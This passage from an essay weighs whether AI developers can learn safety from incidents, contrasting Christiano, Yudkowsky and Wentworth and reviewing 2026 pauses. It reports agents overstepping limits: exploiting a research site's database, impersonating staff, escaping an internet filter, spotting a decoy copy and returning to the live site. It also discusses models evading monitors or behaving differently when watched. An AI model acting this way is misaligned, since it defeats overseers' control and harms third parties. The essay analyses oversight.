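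The best-known general statement of this optimism predates all these events. Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people will probably fail to make advanced AI safe. Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend, and a critical try is one in which failure would be irreversible. But he denied that this prevents developers from learning through experiments and failures beforehand. He gave several reasons:

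- Developers train models continuously as their abilities grow, so there need not be one great leap from harmless systems to dangerous ones.
- Training rewards models for impressive results. Before any model can build something catastrophic, others will therefore have done something slightly less impressive.
- Researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they won't notice the problems behind it, but if they succeed, they can go on to study those.
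- AI systems will help with safety research before they become able to overpower people.

Christiano said he was stating most of his disagreements without arguing for them. Part of what he expected happened in 2026, when agents evaded controls and developers saw it long before any agent caused a catastrophe. OpenAI's search for flaws is also a modest example of AI helping with safety work.

He was much less optimistic about institutions. He expected that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. An airline loses passengers if its aircraft keep crashing, but a developer can still sell a model that misbehaves only in rare tests.

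### The case against

Yudkowsky agreed that developers can learn a great deal from weak systems. But he argued that if a misaligned system is capable enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to investigate the failure and improve the next design. Whatever developers have learned from weak systems must therefore work the first time they apply it to a dangerous one.

He gave reasons to expect that it won't. Some problems may appear only in very capable systems, and others may return after developers seem to have fixed them. For example, a weak model has neither the ability nor the opportunity to deceive its developers in order to gain power later. Researchers could try to produce such problems early and study them, but they would have to foresee all the important ones and find solutions that still work on more capable systems. They would have limited time, because other developers would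 soon be able to build equally dangerous systems.

Aviation's history strengthens this argument. Crashes triggered eight of the ten major safety measures discussed earlier, often after people had overlooked or dismissed a near miss. The aviation industry survived missing those warnings and corrected itself. If the first AI catastrophe is irreversible, developers will have to rely entirely on near misses, which prompted few of aviation's major safety measures.

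John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes how the cycle of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it can break down, including when problems are hidden. He imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training models on human approval has a similar effect, because it corrects the faults people notice but also favours behaviour whose faults they overlook.

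Suppose a developer finds 500 attempted escapes in its logs and trains the next model until the monitor flags none. The new model may no longer try to escape, or it may have learned which actions the monitor flags and avoid only those. The count is zero in either case, and the developer may be worse off than before if it takes the zero as proof of safety.

In Wentworth's other cases, the danger goes unnoticed even though nobody hides it. In one, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. In another, leaded petrol passed its tests because engines ran better on it, and the harm to people's brains became clear only after decades of use in millions of cars. Early testing would not have produced an incident to report in either case.

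Wentworth concluded that people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, since humanity would probably survive the others. His examples show that trial and error can fail, but not how often it will. Feedback can also be partial, and researchers can sometimes find a way to test a seemingly untestable problem on a small scale.

The most direct challenge to the optimistic case is that a capable model may behave differently when someone is watching. Matias and Zhang claim that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. If so, the 1,000 replays could produce a precise estimate of how the model behaves in replays but not of how it behaves when unobserved.

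An incident in October suggests that agents can at least tell a copy of a website from the real one. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to exploit its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site. Twice, the agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's address and went back to it. They were pursuing a task, and there is no sign that they were trying to deceive an investigator. But a model trying to behave well only during tests would need the same ability.

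### What perfect reporting would leave unsolved

Suppose every engineer reported every AI near miss within an hour and every developer read the reports. The police in Philadelphia and the Australian government would have heard much sooner, and each company would have known about the others' faulty tests. Much of the pessimistic case would still stand:

- People can report only what they notice. If a model conceals a failure, or nobody thinks to look for it, the report never gets written.
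- Current models can't provide examples of failures that require abilities they lack.
- Some harms build up too slowly for any single event to look like a warning.
- Reports don't make a company change anything.

Christiano and Yudkowsky would agree on much of this, including the need to succeed on the critical try. They differ mainly over how many of the important problems will first appear in weaker models, where people can study them. Developers could collect some evidence on this by writing down, before they train each generation, which failures they expect and at what rate, and then publishing which failures surprised them. Frequent surprises would be a reason to distrust any claim that the next model is safe. A lack of surprises would be only mildly reassuring, because a well-hidden failure would go unnoticed until it did harm.

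### What developers did in 2026

Companies did act on the year's warnings, at least for a while. The table shows the main pauses and delays.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Other research and work on products continued |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Both resumed on 1 October |
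| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | KTVU mentioned no restart two months later |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research continued |

The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its research and a threshold in its safety rules for dangerous cybersecurity abilities. It used the time to strengthen its training environments. Its new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The 20% increase is a stronger sign of commitment because it will be ongoing and competitors with weaker controls can avoid it.

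The repairs did not prevent the next escape. On 20 September, 33 days after the announcement, a research model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called the resulting pause the company's second in three months. TechSpot says OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to the escape, although KQED's headline suggests that the probing of government sites caused it. The dates support TechSpot's account. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the pause had lasted 11 days when it ended on 1 October, which means it began around the day of the escape.

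OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart. It said its attacking agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could have done so with more effort. In a separate review published on 22 October, METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

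In 2024, before any of this happened, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, warned against feeling confident that catching a model in an escape attempt would persuade companies to withdraw dangerous models (*Buck Shlegeris on AI control*, an episode of the podcast Consistently Candid). The September escape is a fairly close test of his view, although nobody has shown that the model was trying to get free for good. OpenAI stopped training and its own staff's use of its frontier models, which is more than a pessimist might have predicted, but it brought them back after 11 days.

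OpenAI's decision to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against Shlegeris's doubt. Its own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up revenue, at least for a time, because of what the model might do.

The record suggests that a vivid warning can make a developer pause for days or weeks and repair specific faults, but it doesn't show that a warning would make a developer abandon a line of research. The evidence is also selective, because outsiders know mostly about incidents that companies disclosed. If a company had caught an escape in private and carried on, the incident would probably be missing from the record.

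*Coordinated Pausing*, an older paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, pause certain work whenever a model fails, and notify other developers, who would pause too. Companies had no such arrangement in 2026. Each chose its own reasons for stopping and its own standard for restarting, so a company that stopped could expect its rivals to gain on it.

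Anthropic's six-week delay in November is harder to interpret as a response to a warning, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, was moving more than 100 other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The year's incidents may still have contributed to the delay, since they had increased the pressure on every developer. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not panic at the delay.

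### How the pace of AI changes the value of a warning

A lesson is most useful if developers act on it before they replace the system it concerns. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer releases a new generation of models every four months, and an incident occurs just after one release. If 30% of the existing lessons stop applying with each later generation, the share that is still useful falls quickly as the developer delays acting on them.

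| Time for a lesson to become practice | New generations released by then | Share of lessons that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 100% |
| 5 months | 1 | 70% |
| 12 months | 3 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% |
| 24 months | 6 | 12% |

If an AI developer releases a new generation every four months and a lesson takes a year to learn, the developer has already run two whole generations without it and is releasing a third, and about two thirds of what it learned is out of date. An airline that takes a year to learn something about an aircraft it will fly for 25 years loses only 4% of the benefit. Aviation's delays can be much longer than a year, though. The work on unnecessary terrain warnings took about ten years, and the AI developer would have released 30 generations in that time.

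If models improve twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a lesson goes out of date in about half the time, so a safety team that works at the same speed as last year falls behind.

Lessons about a model's surroundings probably last longer than lessons about its behaviour. OpenAI barred internet access before it resumed training, which should help whether or not the next model stops when it meets a restriction. Even these lessons can become outdated, because more capable agents find new weaknesses. They also take time to spread. For example, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. Users received the correction only after OpenAI reported the flaw, and OpenAI did not announce the flaw until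 October. In the example, two new generations of models would have appeared between February and October.

The fast pace also makes some warnings more valuable. Developers see more failures each month, and a fault they correct today could otherwise end up in a far more dangerous system next year. Ignoring a warning therefore becomes riskier, as does waiting for more evidence.

A one-off delay of six weeks gives a developer only a little more time to learn. In the example, the next three releases would come after 5.5, 9.5 and 13.5 months, so a lesson that takes a year would be ready six weeks before the third. If the developer cut that year to three months, the lesson would be ready before the next model even without a delay. A delay therefore helps most if the company uses it to make repairs and monitoring faster, which is partly what Anthropic says it is doing.

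Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), which attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Past incidents suggest that 14 days is too short to rely on. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover that its agents had breached the Medicare portal. If a new model's failures took as long to notice, a 14-day wait would end before either came to light, while a 90-day wait would be long enough for both.

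Governments are slower still. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. A law written in response to the failures of one generation of AI models could easily take effect several generations later.

The proposals that deal with this best would delay the next model until the lesson has been learned, however long that takes. Amodei wants a law that blocks companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a similar series of steps, in which a company must show that it has protected itself against the risks of each level before it moves up. Their first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. They did not explain what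 would happen to a company that broke the rules. Any such rule depends on someone being able to tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has only become better at hiding it.
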